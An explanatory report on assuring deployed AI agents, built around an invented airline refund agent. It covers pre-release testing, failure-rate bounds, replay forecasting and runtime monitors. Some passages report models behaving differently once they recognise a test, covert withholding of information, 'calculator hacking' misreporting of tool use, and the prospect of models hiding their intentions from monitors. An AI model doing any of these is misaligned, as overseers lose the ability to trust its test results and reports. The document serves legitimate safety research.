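# Assurance techniques for deployed AI systems: behavioural validation, runtime verification, confidence scoring and output validation

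## What does it mean to assure an AI system, and how does that differ from a guarantee?

AI assurance is the practice of collecting evidence about an AI system and arranging it into an argument, so that people deciding whether to rely on the system can judge how much confidence it deserves. Engineers adopted the idea from aviation, rail and nuclear power, where appearing to work in a trial is not enough to justify putting a system into service. The system's developer, the company that deploys it, or an outside firm can do this work. The UK Government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* sets out how ministers hope to build a market of outside assurance firms.

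Much of the evidence about a system that is in use, or about to be, comes from four families of technique. Behavioural validation means testing what the system does on chosen or sampled inputs, before release and again after changes. Runtime verification means checking the events of a running system against a precisely written rule. Confidence scoring means estimating, as a number, how likely an output is to be correct. Output validation means checking a finished output against requirements or evidence before anyone uses it.

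All of these can raise confidence without providing a guarantee. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), uses the term "ensurance" for anything that guarantees a result, and states that assurance guarantees neither trustworthiness nor complete safety. Assurance offers a reasoned case that bad events are unlikely.

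In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) consider a system assured when there are good reasons to believe that the rate of certain harmful behaviours will stay below some numerical bound, such as one in a million uses. They welcome recent work on making AI more reliable, but say it does not amount to assurance because it does not justify any such bound.

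A guarantee is stronger but narrower than assurance. It is a statement that something cannot happen, or happens with at most a stated probability, and it applies only if all of its listed assumptions hold.

### Verification, validation and the safety case

Verification checks a system against its specification, the written rule or requirement for its behaviour, while validation checks it against what people need. Dstl summarises verification as "did we build the thing right?" and validation as "did we build the right thing?" An airline program that pays refunds exactly as specified passes verification, but it fails validation if the specification misstates the airline's policy. Bloomfield and Rushby add that engineers can, in principle, do verification with perfect accuracy. They can't do the same for validation because it depends on assumptions about the outside world, which Bloomfield and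 Rushby count among the most fault-prone parts of engineering.

Casper and Mindermann (2026) use the same pair of questions in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* and warn that other authors define the words differently. The warning is fair, because much of what is called "output validation" consists of checking that a form has the right fields, which is verification under the definitions above.

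A safety case is a document that pulls the evidence together into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates its formal introduction in the UK to the nuclear industry in 1965. The argument is structured like a tree. One large claim at the top, for instance that a refund system is safe enough to serve customers, is supported by layers of smaller claims, with test results, measurements and records at the bottom. A good case also includes evidence against the system, and Dstl advises that a team that has found none has probably not looked hard enough.

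Feakins and colleagues criticise how AI developers have borrowed the safety case. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers build the safety case from the start of design and maintain it until they retire the system. Research on safety cases for the most capable AI models mostly starts at the end of development, when the developer tests the finished model, finds no unacceptable behaviour and argues for release. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that a test flight without a crash is only a small part of the argument. The criticism partly applies to the four techniques too, since they mostly examine a system after it has been built.

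### Why there is no line of code to point to

AI developers rely heavily on testing at the end of development, whereas conventional software assurance traces requirements to code. Developers break a broad requirement, such as "never pay the same refund twice", into more detailed ones and link those to particular lines of code. An inspector can check every step, then confirm that any code not linked to a requirement does no harm.

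A language model has no such trail. It is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, and its behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers adjusted by training on an enormous collection of text. No programmer wrote the rule it follows when it determines that a passenger is owed money. According to Dstl, much of what such a system is required to do is specified imprecisely in its training data. When a test fails, it can be hard to know what to change.

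*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) covers the whole system around the model and argues that traditional safety cases rely on clear boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, none of which current generative AI has.

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that designers should put as little trust as possible in the learned component and surround it with simpler guards that people understand. They contrast this with building confidence in the model itself through careful training and examination. They think both approaches have merit and expect real systems to combine them, partly because a guard often needs AI of its own to perceive its surroundings. A guard on a self-driving car, for example, must recognise other vehicles.

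### Output, action and outcome

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page on the airline's website that said the opposite. Moffatt booked two flights at full price and applied for the reduced rate, but the airline refused. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

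The case shows the difference between output and outcome, which are easy to confuse. The *output* is the text or data that a system produces, here a wrong sentence about refunds. The *outcome* is what then happens in the world. Here, a passenger lost money and the airline faced an order against it. The chatbot caused this with text alone, without changing a booking or moving money.

Newer systems also take actions. Casper and Mindermann define an AI agent as a system that can make plans, work through tasks of several steps and interact with its environment, with little or no human oversight. An agent acts through tools, which are functions of other software that it can call, for example to look up a booking or send a payment. Most checks cover outputs and actions, because those pass through the operator's own computers. Bloomfield and Rushby, crediting Michael Jackson, say that requirements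 should mostly describe changes in the world. Those changes are what people care about, but they come one step after the outputs and actions being checked.

### A refund agent, invented

Suppose an airline uses a language-model agent to handle 10,000 refund requests a day. Without any checks, the agent would issue a harmful refund in 1 of every 500 requests, or 20 a day. A harmful refund might go to the wrong person or to someone who wasn't owed one. The airline and its figures are invented, but the scale is plausible. Microsoft's *How Azure AI helped Air India reinvent customer service* (2026), a vendor's account of its own product, reports that Air India's assistant handles about 40,000 customer queries of all kinds a day.

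τ-bench, a research test for agents that use tools, has a similar set-up. It includes an airline whose rules appear in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025). The agent may cancel a trip only if no part of it has been flown; otherwise, it must transfer the case. The booking software does not check the cancellation rules, so if the agent cancels a trip wrongly, the cancellation still goes through.

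Suppose a passenger has flown to Lisbon, still holds the return half of the ticket, and asks for the whole $640 fare back. Under a similar rule, a member of staff should handle this request, but the AI agent fails to account for the flown leg and prepares a full refund.

Behavioural validation took place weeks earlier, when testers ran the agent on several thousand old requests, some with half-used tickets, and counted the wrong refunds. The airline therefore knows roughly how often the agent makes this mistake and may have fixed the worst of it before release, but that testing does not stop today's refund.

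Runtime verification checks the agent's actions while it is working. A monitor is a program that reads the trace, the time-ordered record of events. In this case, the trace contains a booking lookup followed by a request to pay $640. The airline requires a member of staff to approve any refund above $500 before it is paid. The trace contains no approval, so the monitor reports a violation and the payment software withholds the money. The same mistake on a $400 ticket would have passed, because the rule covers only refund amounts and not whether any legs have been flown.

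Confidence scoring attaches a number, say 0.7, to the agent's decision that the passenger qualifies. The airline sends any decision scored below 0.9 to a person, including this one. That helps only if decisions with low scores are wrong more often than those with high scores.

Output validation comes last, after the refund form is complete but before anyone acts on it. A checker compares the form with the booking record, finds the used leg and rejects the form. It would also have caught the $400 ticket if the booking record was up to date.

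### Proofs, bounds and observed rates

What may the airline claim after doing all this? That depends on the kind of statement its evidence supports.

A **proof** covers every possible run of a system, under stated assumptions. Engineers could prove that the payment software never releases more than $500 in one refund without prior approval, whatever text the model produces. They would have to assume that every refund passes through that software, nobody can forge an approval, and the computer runs the code correctly. The proof would not rule out an incorrect refund of $400.

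Casper and Mindermann say formal proof can help show that the code around a model, or the measures that contain it, have particular safety properties, but that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how the most advanced systems behave. Bloomfield and Rushby call the existing proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI" speculative.

A **statistical bound** is a claim, made with a stated level of confidence, that a rate lies below some figure. Suppose the airline switches its checks on, draws 3,000 requests at random from normal traffic, has experts examine each one and finds no harmful refunds. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, the chance of finding none would be less than 5%. The airline can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

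Bloomfield and Rushby point out that such a claim assumes that the sample is drawn at random from real use, that each case is judged correctly, and that the future resembles the past. They also show that if a system has run for *n* hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has only about an even chance of running another *n* hours without failing. Airliners need a catastrophic failure rate of about one in a billion hours, which would take around a billion hours, or 115,000 years, to show by testing alone. Aviation reaches that level of assurance by combining a feasible amount of testing with a thorough understanding of the design, but that understanding is missing for learned systems.

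Refunds need far less assurance than that. On Bloomfield and Rushby's rough scale, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 corresponds to weak assurance and 1 in a million to modest assurance. For the airline, those rates mean ten harmful refunds a day and one every hundred days, respectively.

An **observed rate** is a count of what has already happened. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of American roads, which have about 40,000 deaths a year, or a little over 10 per billion miles. That figure is solid and useful, but it doesn't guarantee next year's rate, just as 20 harmful refunds out of yesterday's 10,000 doesn't guarantee tomorrow's. A proof and a statistical bound are both conditional guarantees, whereas an observed rate is only a record of the past until someone adds an argument for why the future will be similar.

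### Misses, false alarms and a change in the weather

A check's *miss rate* is the share of bad cases it lets through, and its *false alarm rate* is the share of good cases it wrongly flags. In Dstl's medical example, telling a sick person that they are healthy may well be the worse mistake, but treating a healthy person also has drawbacks. A single accuracy figure does not show which of these mistakes a system tends to make.

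The *base rate*, meaning how common bad cases are before any check, matters just as much. Suppose the airline's checker has a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 2%. It catches 18 of the day's 20 harmful refunds, but also flags about 200 of the 9,980 good ones. Staff then have about 218 flagged refunds to review, and only about 1 in 12 is harmful. If 1 in 20 requests were harmful instead of 1 in 500, about 70% of the same checker's flags would be correct. Staff who see eleven false alarms for every real one may start approving flagged refunds without reviewing them properly, and testing the checker alone would not reveal this.

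Each of these figures comes from a particular set of cases. *Distribution shift* is the difference between the cases used to test or tune a system and the cases it meets in use. As Dstl puts it, a good test score gives confidence only for the data in the test, and nobody should expect a vehicle designed for American interstates to do well on British country roads. The airline took its measurements in a quiet June. In January a storm grounds 300 flights overnight, and the new requests are full of half-used tickets, rebookings and hotel bills. The 1 in 500 figure, the checker's two error rates and the bound from the 3,000 clean requests may no longer hold. The proof about the payment software still applies, unless someone switches that software off to clear the queue.

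## What can testing before release show about behaviour in use?

The airline's June figures came from behavioural validation on old requests. Whether the airline can rely on them once passengers are using the agent depends on how the testers picked the requests, how many they ran, and whether the agent behaves the same way outside the test.

### From a rule to a set of tests

Testers start by stating the behaviour they want, precisely enough that two people would agree on whether the agent met it. For example, "If the passenger has flown any leg of the trip, transfer the case to staff and pay nothing" is precise enough, whereas "Handle half-used tickets properly" is too vague. They then write test cases, such as a return ticket with the outward leg flown, or a passenger who insists that a flight was cancelled when the record shows that it flew. They write down the expected result for each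 case, run the agent and compare its response with that result. They should run each case several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same text.

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Verification of the learned model*, guidance from the University of York, requires test data to be separate from training data, because a model may have memorised cases it has already seen. The airline can keep its own test requests out of any further training, but it can't follow the guidance fully because it can't inspect everything the model's developer used.

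Some useful tests don't need a known right answer. An *invariance test* makes a change that shouldn't matter, such as a different passenger name or a spelling mistake, and the agent fails if its decision changes. A *directional test* makes a change that should push the result a known way. For instance, adding a flown leg to a booking should never increase the refund. Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues combined both kinds with simple pass-or-fail cases in CheckList, a method they published in 2020. It predates ChatGPT, and they mostly tested programs with narrower jobs, such as deciding whether a review was positive.

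The general idea is older and is called *metamorphic testing*. Testers compare the outputs for related inputs when nobody knows the correct output for either. Suppose two experts disagree about what the airline owes on a storm claim. Testers can still submit the claim twice with the receipts in a different order and check that the refunds match. A mismatch proves that at least one refund is wrong, but a match doesn't prove that either is right, because the agent may have made the same mistake twice.

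### Sampling from expected use

Tests like these find faults, but they don't show how often the agent will fail in use. If it fails 40 of 200 deliberately hard cases, it won't necessarily fail 20% of passengers. To estimate the failure rate, testers need requests drawn at random from the traffic they expect.

*Replay* means running the new agent on recorded requests. This takes little effort, but the recorded passenger was replying to the old agent. If the new agent asks a different question, the passenger's next recorded message may no longer make sense.

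*Shadow running* means feeding live requests to the new agent while the existing process still handles them. The airline records what the agent would have done but doesn't act on it. This means the agent's mistakes can't lose anyone money, but the airline also can't observe how passengers react to the agent.

In a *limited release*, the agent handles a small share of real requests, perhaps 1%, and the airline raises the share only while the results stay good. Passengers do react to the agent at this stage, and its mistakes have real consequences.

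The airline has to repeat much of this work whenever it changes the agent. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that even a repair can undo earlier evidence, because it may introduce a new fault with no limit on how bad it could be. The only way they see to gain confidence in the repair is to run the software for a long time without a failure. They were writing about ordinary programs, where an engineer changes a few known lines. When a developer retrains a language model, its behaviour may change on requests unrelated to the reason for the update. Rerunning the old tests will show whether known mistakes have come back, but the airline needs a fresh random sample before it can claim a rate for the new version.

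### How many clean trials are enough?

The airline earlier claimed, from 3,000 randomly chosen requests without a harmful refund, that the true rate was below 1 in 1,000. The calculation behind that claim is short. Suppose each request independently goes wrong with probability p. One request goes right with probability 1 − p, and all n go right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p would make a clean run very unlikely, so the testers look for the value at which the chance of a clean run falls to 5%:

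(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. Therefore, n trials without a failure support an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate, with 95% confidence.

For a bound of 1 in 1,000, the airline needs about 3,000 trials with no harmful refunds. For 1 in a million, it needs about 3 million, which is 300 days of its traffic. Running the agent that many times is easier than judging whether each refund was right. If an expert needs five minutes for each request, 3,000 requests take 250 hours and 3 million take 250,000 hours, or roughly 140 years of one person's work. If the testers find one harmful refund, they need about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000 for the 1 in 1,000 bound.

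An AI model could do the judging, but it would make errors. If it misses half of the harmful refunds at random, 3,000 apparently clean trials support a bound of only 1 in 500, which may be tolerable. If it never detects one kind of harmful refund, no number of apparently clean trials gives any bound for that kind.

The same arithmetic makes such testing impractical for aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, NASA, 1993) considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for about 10 billion hours on average before it fails. Observing one failure would take more than a million years with one test unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units running at once.

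Butler and Finelli also asked whether engineers could avoid the problem by fixing faults as they found them and projecting the improvement forward. They used failure data from six programs. For one program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a rational observer should believe after a period without failures. If the observer starts with no knowledge of the system and sees it run for t₀ hours without failure, the probability that it survives another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). When t equals t₀, this is the even chance that Bloomfield and Rushby cite. After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has only a 1 in 10 chance of surviving the next 9,000. To conclude from a thousand-hour test that the system will probably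 run for a million hours, an observer must more or less believe it before the test starts.

The best-known version of the argument is about self-driving cars and comes from Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, published in 2016 by the American research organisation RAND. *Driving to Safety* starts from the death rate on American roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by the rate). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries and crashes are much more common, so by the same method a few million miles without any could show that their rates are acceptable.

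*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every one. Littlewood and Strigini are more pessimistic, but they set no fixed limit on what testing can show. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which looks back at their 1993 paper, they complained that other authors kept crediting them with such a limit, for example one failure in 10,000 demands. What testers can show depends on the system and on how much testing they can afford, and cheaper computing has allowed far more simulated testing since 1993. In their view, that makes other doubts more important, such as whether the simulated surroundings are realistic and whether the means of judging each result can be trusted.

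Butler and Finelli also describe an easier case, in which a system receives one input a month and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second. They calculate that 16 days of testing would then be enough even for the aviation target. A refund agent is much more like that system than like a flight controller. Its requests are mostly separate from one another, testers can run them faster than they arrive, and the airline needs a bound nearer 1 in 1,000 than 1 in a billion. The airline can run enough trials, so its main difficulty is making them resemble real use.

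### Forecasting failures too rare to see

When no request in a test causes a harmful refund, the results don't show which requests were more likely to cause one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this missing information in the form of each request's *elicitation probability*, the probability that the model misbehaves when it answers that exact request. A request with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 will almost certainly pass a single test. But if 10,000 such requests arrive, the chance that the model misbehaves on at least one is about 63%.

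Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, found that the highest elicitation probabilities in a sample tend to increase in a regular way with sample size. For each sample size n, they consider the elicitation probability that only the riskiest 1 in n requests reach. Plotting −ln of this threshold against n on logarithmic scales gives points that lie close to a straight line when n is large. The method fits the line to the ten riskiest requests in a small test and extends it to larger n.

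The airline could apply this as follows, using invented numbers. Testers try 1,000 requests many times each. The riskiest 1 in 100 have an elicitation probability of at least 0.0001, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 reach 0.001. The value of −ln(probability) therefore falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a drop of a quarter for a tenfold increase in n. If it drops by a quarter for each of the next two tenfold increases, it reaches 3.9, or a probability of about 0.02. The riskiest request in 100,000 is therefore forecast to produce a harmful refund about 2% of the time, far more often than any request in the test.

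To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all designed to get a model to give instructions for making the substance. They split the requests into small test sets and much larger sets that stood in for real use, then forecast how risky the riskiest request in each large set would be. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of set sizes and models, 72% were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If those two figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

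The forecasting method did better than a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the whole sample. Its mistakes were also less dangerous, because it underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. In most of these experiments, "misbehaviour" meant one specific harmful sentence, because calculating its probability takes little computation, but a model can express the same harmful content in many ways. In a smaller experiment that looked for a telltale keyword anywhere in the answer, the forecasts remained fairly accurate.

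Unlike a statistical bound such as 3/n, the forecast has no stated level of confidence, and Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the improvements still to make. They also assume that requests in use come from the same distribution as requests in the test. Their largest extrapolation was about a thousandfold, and they always forecast from one set of generated requests to another. They point out that real adversaries may change their requests in response to the model. For example, a passenger who finds a wording that works is likely to use it again, and so are others who read about it online.

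### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tested a way to use real conversations to forecast how often a model will misbehave after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took users' conversations with an existing model, removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message and had the unreleased model write the next reply. Another AI model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to deceiving the user about the use of a tool. The share of bad replies is the forecast for the rate after release. OpenAI can later measure the forecast's error by running the same grader on real traffic.

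Williams and colleagues applied this to four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. They fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, although they had changed the method after the model's release. The forecasts for the three earlier models were retrospective.

When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the kinds of disallowed content that OpenAI also tests with deliberately difficult prompts, the replayed conversations were right 92% of the time and the difficult prompts 54%. The difference matters to a company deciding whether a new model is safer than the last, because 54% is hardly better than chance.

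The forecasts of actual rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared them with the assumption that every rate would be the same as the previous model's. Replay was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average. Many rates had barely changed, and in those cases assuming no change is hard to improve on.

The largest forecasting error was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, where a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. At the airline's volume, that would mean three or four cases a day instead of one every six days.

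Williams and colleagues found that most of their largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the live product. Changes in what users were asking mattered less. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect copy of the live product. They say they have since fixed the difference they most suspect of causing the errors.

Real use is much harder to reproduce exactly when an agent uses tools. The agent's next step depends on what a database or website returns, and running an untested agent on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' responses, drawing on about 120,000 recorded sessions of OpenAI employees working with the company's coding agent. They gave this simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time,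 a collection of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A third model was then asked to identify which sessions were real. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the rate expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulator had none of these resources.

However, a believable tool response can still be wrong. If the simulator invents a plausible booking record in which the Lisbon passenger never flew, the refund agent may correctly pay the full fare, and the test will miss the mistake. A frozen copy of the real booking database would be more useful to the airline than a convincing imitation.

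Outside testers can't see a company's private traffic, but they can run a similar test on public conversations. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. In 63.9% of cases, the method correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less. It is therefore useful for roughly comparing models, but gives weak support for a particular rate of misbehaviour.

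All of these results come from OpenAI's study of its own models. The study used ChatGPT conversations, except in the tool simulation, which used coding sessions. The ChatGPT experiments excluded traffic from businesses that connect their own software to the models, which is how an airline would probably run its agent. A replay of 1 million conversations will also probably still miss a failure that happens once in 10 million.

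### When the model recognises the test

Everything so far assumes that the agent treats a test request like a real one. A language model might not, because test requests often look artificial. They may have round sums of money, passengers with no travel history, or the tidy format of an exam question.

Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 could tell tests from real use by asking it to classify complete sessions. It classified between 98.9% and 100% of the sessions from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mainly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

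A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so Williams and colleagues also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for remarks that it was in a test. Such remarks appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of sessions in tests designed to reveal deception or cheating, but in only 0.018% of sessions in real use. Replayed conversations came much closer, with rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use on every measure of test recognition. This is probably the best argument for replay, even where its forecasts are rough.

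A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Some of the tests in that comparison come from a study that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published with OpenAI in September 2025. The researchers trained two OpenAI models to avoid covert actions, such as deliberately withholding information from a user, and covert actions became much rarer in their tests. But the trained models' reasoning also mentioned more often that they might be in a test. Covert actions became less common when the researchers strengthened that belief and more common when they weakened it. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore disappear outside the test. The training was experimental, so the results don't describe a model that OpenAI released to the public.

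This is a worse problem for the airline's 3/n bound than a small sample would be. More trials reduce the uncertainty that comes from chance, but if the agent is more careful in tests than at work, 3 million clean tests would only give a very precise estimate of how it behaves in tests. Written reasoning is also an imperfect guide. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions, in which case a search for remarks about tests would find nothing.

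### Releasing in stages

The airline may not have to settle everything before release. It could start small and keep testing on real requests, with passengers responding to the agent it actually uses. Laplante and Kuhn (2022), in *AI Assurance for the Public*, argue for such continuous assurance after delivery, under the motto "trust but verify, continuously".

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a version for aircraft that they call bootstrapping. A fleet may need to fly a billion hours without a serious failure over its whole life, but perhaps only 100,000 in its first year, when few aircraft are flying. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that 10,000 hours of testing without a failure can support that first year of flying if engineers have already examined the design and are 95% confident that it contains no faults. The first year's flying then provides evidence for the second year, and so on.

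The safety researcher Philip Koopman objects to bootstrapping that rests only on tests and accumulated experience, but Bloomfield and Rushby report that he accepts it where engineers have good prior reasons to trust the design. His objection applies to the refund agent, because nobody can examine a language model's design and become 95% confident that it has no faults. Early users also carry more of the risk. An airline may reasonably accept this because it can correct a wrong refund or compensate the passenger, but a hospital using a similar agent to choose drug doses would find it much harder to justify.

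Staged release still limits the damage, as the zero-failure arithmetic shows. Suppose the agent handles 1% of requests, or 100 a day, and staff review all of them. If an update raises the rate of harmful refunds to 1 in 100, there is about a 95% chance that staff will see at least one within three days, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. By then the agent will have issued about three harmful refunds. If the same thing happens after full release, and staff review a random 100 of the 10,000 daily requests, they have the same chance of noticing within three days, but the agent will have issued about 300 harmful refunds by then.

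## How does runtime verification turn a rule into a monitor?

Staff might review only 100 of the day's 10,000 refunds, while a monitor can check every one as it happens. The monitor needs a rule precise enough for a program to apply. Runtime verification provides languages for writing such rules and methods for turning them into monitors automatically.

*Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) contrasts runtime verification with model checking, in which a program examines every possible run of a system in advance. Model checking needs a complete description of the system, and there are often too many situations to examine. A monitor needs only the events of the current run, so it works even when nobody can inspect the system's internals, as with a language model. But if the monitor finds no violation, that result applies only to that run.

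### Events, traces and atomic facts

Each event in a trace has a name, a time and usually some data. For example, approve(A) at 09:00 means a staff member approved a refund of order A at nine o'clock.

Engineers build rules from *atomic facts*, which are statements the monitor treats as true or false at each point in the trace, such as "staff approved order A". The monitor doesn't verify that they are correct. Engineers have to add code to record relevant events wherever they happen. If the agent can pay a refund by a route without that code, the monitor has no record of the refund to check.

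*Temporal logic* combines atomic facts with operators about time. Past-time temporal logic looks backwards from the current event. The monitoring tool described in *Reelay* (2026) provides the standard operators:

- **previous p**: p held at the event just before this one.
- **once p**: p holds now or held at some earlier point.
- **historically p**: p has held at every point up to now.
- **p since q**: q held at some point, and p has held from then until now.

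These operators need little memory. According to *Multi-Property Temporal Logic Monitoring* (2026), an operator without a time limit needs only the state at the previous step. For example, "once p" is true now if p is true now or if "once p" was true at the previous event, so the monitor stores one yes-or-no value, however long the trace becomes. Likewise, "p since q" is true now if q is true now, or if p is true now and "p since q" was true at the previous event.

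When a rule concerns particular orders and hours, one value is no longer enough, and the airline needs *metric first-order temporal logic*, which also handles data and time limits.

### The 24-hour rule

Suppose the airline stops relying on its $500 threshold and adopts a stricter rule: every refund needs an approval of that order within the last 24 hours. As a formula, this is:

always, for every order x: refund(x) → once[0, 24 h] approve(x)

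The arrow means "if the left side is true, the right side must also be true". The brackets give the permitted age of the approval. A refund at time t requires an approval of the same order at some time s, with t − s between 0 and 24 hours.

Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017), in *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*, describe a program that checks rules of this kind, either live or on stored logs. MonPoly looks for violations by searching for cases that make the opposite of the rule true:

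refund(x) and not once[0, 24 h] approve(x)

If an order x fits this formula, the agent refunded it without a recent approval. The monitor can therefore report which order broke the rule and when.

To do this, the monitor stores the time of the latest approval for each order. It doesn't need earlier approvals, because if the latest one is too old, they are too. *TEMPORA* (2025) uses this shortcut for any time window that covers a fixed period up to the present. The monitor can also delete each entry after 24 hours. If staff approve at most 10,000 orders in any 24 hours, the monitor never has to store more than about 10,000 entries.

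Here is the monitor at work on a short trace:

| Time | Event | Latest approval of that order | Verdict on the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | approve(A) | 09:00, newly stored | No refund to check |
| 10:00 | refund(A) | 1 hour ago | Allowed |
| 11:00 | refund(B) | None | Violation |
| 11:05 | refund(A) | 2 hours 5 minutes ago | Allowed |
| 10:00 next day | refund(A) | 25 hours ago, expired | Violation |

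The refund at 11:05 is harmful because the airline has refunded order A twice. The monitor still applied the rule correctly, since the rule doesn't limit how many refunds one approval can cover.

The airline could catch the second payment with a different rule: the refunds for an order must never add up to more than its fare. MonPoly can check such a rule because it can add up amounts. Basin and colleagues illustrate this with a bank that lets each customer withdraw at most $10,000 in 30 days. Alice withdraws $6,000 on day 10 and another $6,000 on day 30, so the monitor reports a violation with a total of $12,000. Charlie withdraws $2,000 on day 20 and $9,000 on day 60. These add up to $11,000, but he doesn't break the rule because the withdrawals are more than 30 days apart.

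Small changes to a rule can change how much the monitor has to store. If the total refunded must never exceed the fare, with no time limit, the monitor has to keep a total for every order the agent has ever refunded. If an approval must be between one and 24 hours old, storing only the latest approval is no longer enough. With approvals at 09:00 and 11:30 and a refund at noon, the 11:30 approval is too recent, but the 09:00 one is valid. Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2008), in *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties*, proved that, for a restricted class of rules, the memory grows no faster than a polynomial in the amount of data seen so far. This rules out exponential growth, but memory use could still become a problem for a monitor that has to run for years.

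The "since" operator lets the rule account for withdrawn approvals. The airline could replace the right side of its formula with "not withdraw(x) since[0, 24 h] approve(x)", meaning that staff approved the order within the past 24 hours and haven't withdrawn the approval since. The monitor then deletes the stored time whenever staff withdraw an approval.

All of these rules look backwards, so the monitor can give its verdict as soon as the agent requests a refund, in time to withhold the money. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) identifies this as the advantage of past-time rules. If a rule instead says that every approved refund must reach the passenger within seven days, the monitor may have to wait a week to give its verdict. Engineers can rewrite such a rule to look backwards, but each verdict is then about an approval from a week earlier.

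### Satisfied, violated or undecided

Bauer and colleagues argue that a monitor needs a third verdict for the time it spends waiting. They define the verdicts by considering every way in which the trace so far could continue:

- The rule is **satisfied** if every possible continuation obeys it.
- It is **violated** if no possible continuation obeys it.
- It is **undecided** if some continuations obey it and others don't.

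One example is the rule that the agent must not refund anything in a conversation until it has checked the passenger's identity. At the start, the verdict is undecided. If the agent pays a refund first, the rule is violated, and a later identity check can't undo that. If it checks the passenger's identity first, the rule is satisfied whatever happens next. The monitor can stop in either case. A monitor with only two verdicts would have to report success or failure at the start of the conversation, before either had happened, which would be misleading.

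Bauer and colleagues also show how to build such a monitor from a formula. A program constructs two state machines, one that accepts the infinite traces that obey the rule and one that accepts those that break it. It then finds each machine's dead ends, the states from which no continuation could be accepted. The monitor runs both machines as events arrive. The rule is violated if the "obey" machine has only dead ends left, and satisfied if the "break" machine does. Otherwise, the verdict is undecided. This method gives a definite verdict at the earliest event that justifies one.

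In the worst case, the monitor's size grows doubly exponentially with the formula's length. This would make a moderately long rule unusable, but it seems rare in practice. Bauer and colleagues applied the method to 97 formulas from a published collection of specifications for real systems. Of these, 54 could produce a verdict, and their monitors had about as many states as the formulas had symbols.

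The table gave a verdict on each event, but the three verdicts here apply to the 24-hour rule as a whole. The rule is undecided until 11:00, when the refund of order B violates it permanently. The verdict can never be "satisfied", because the next refund might always break the rule. An airline also wants to know about later violations, so a tool like MonPoly keeps reporting them.

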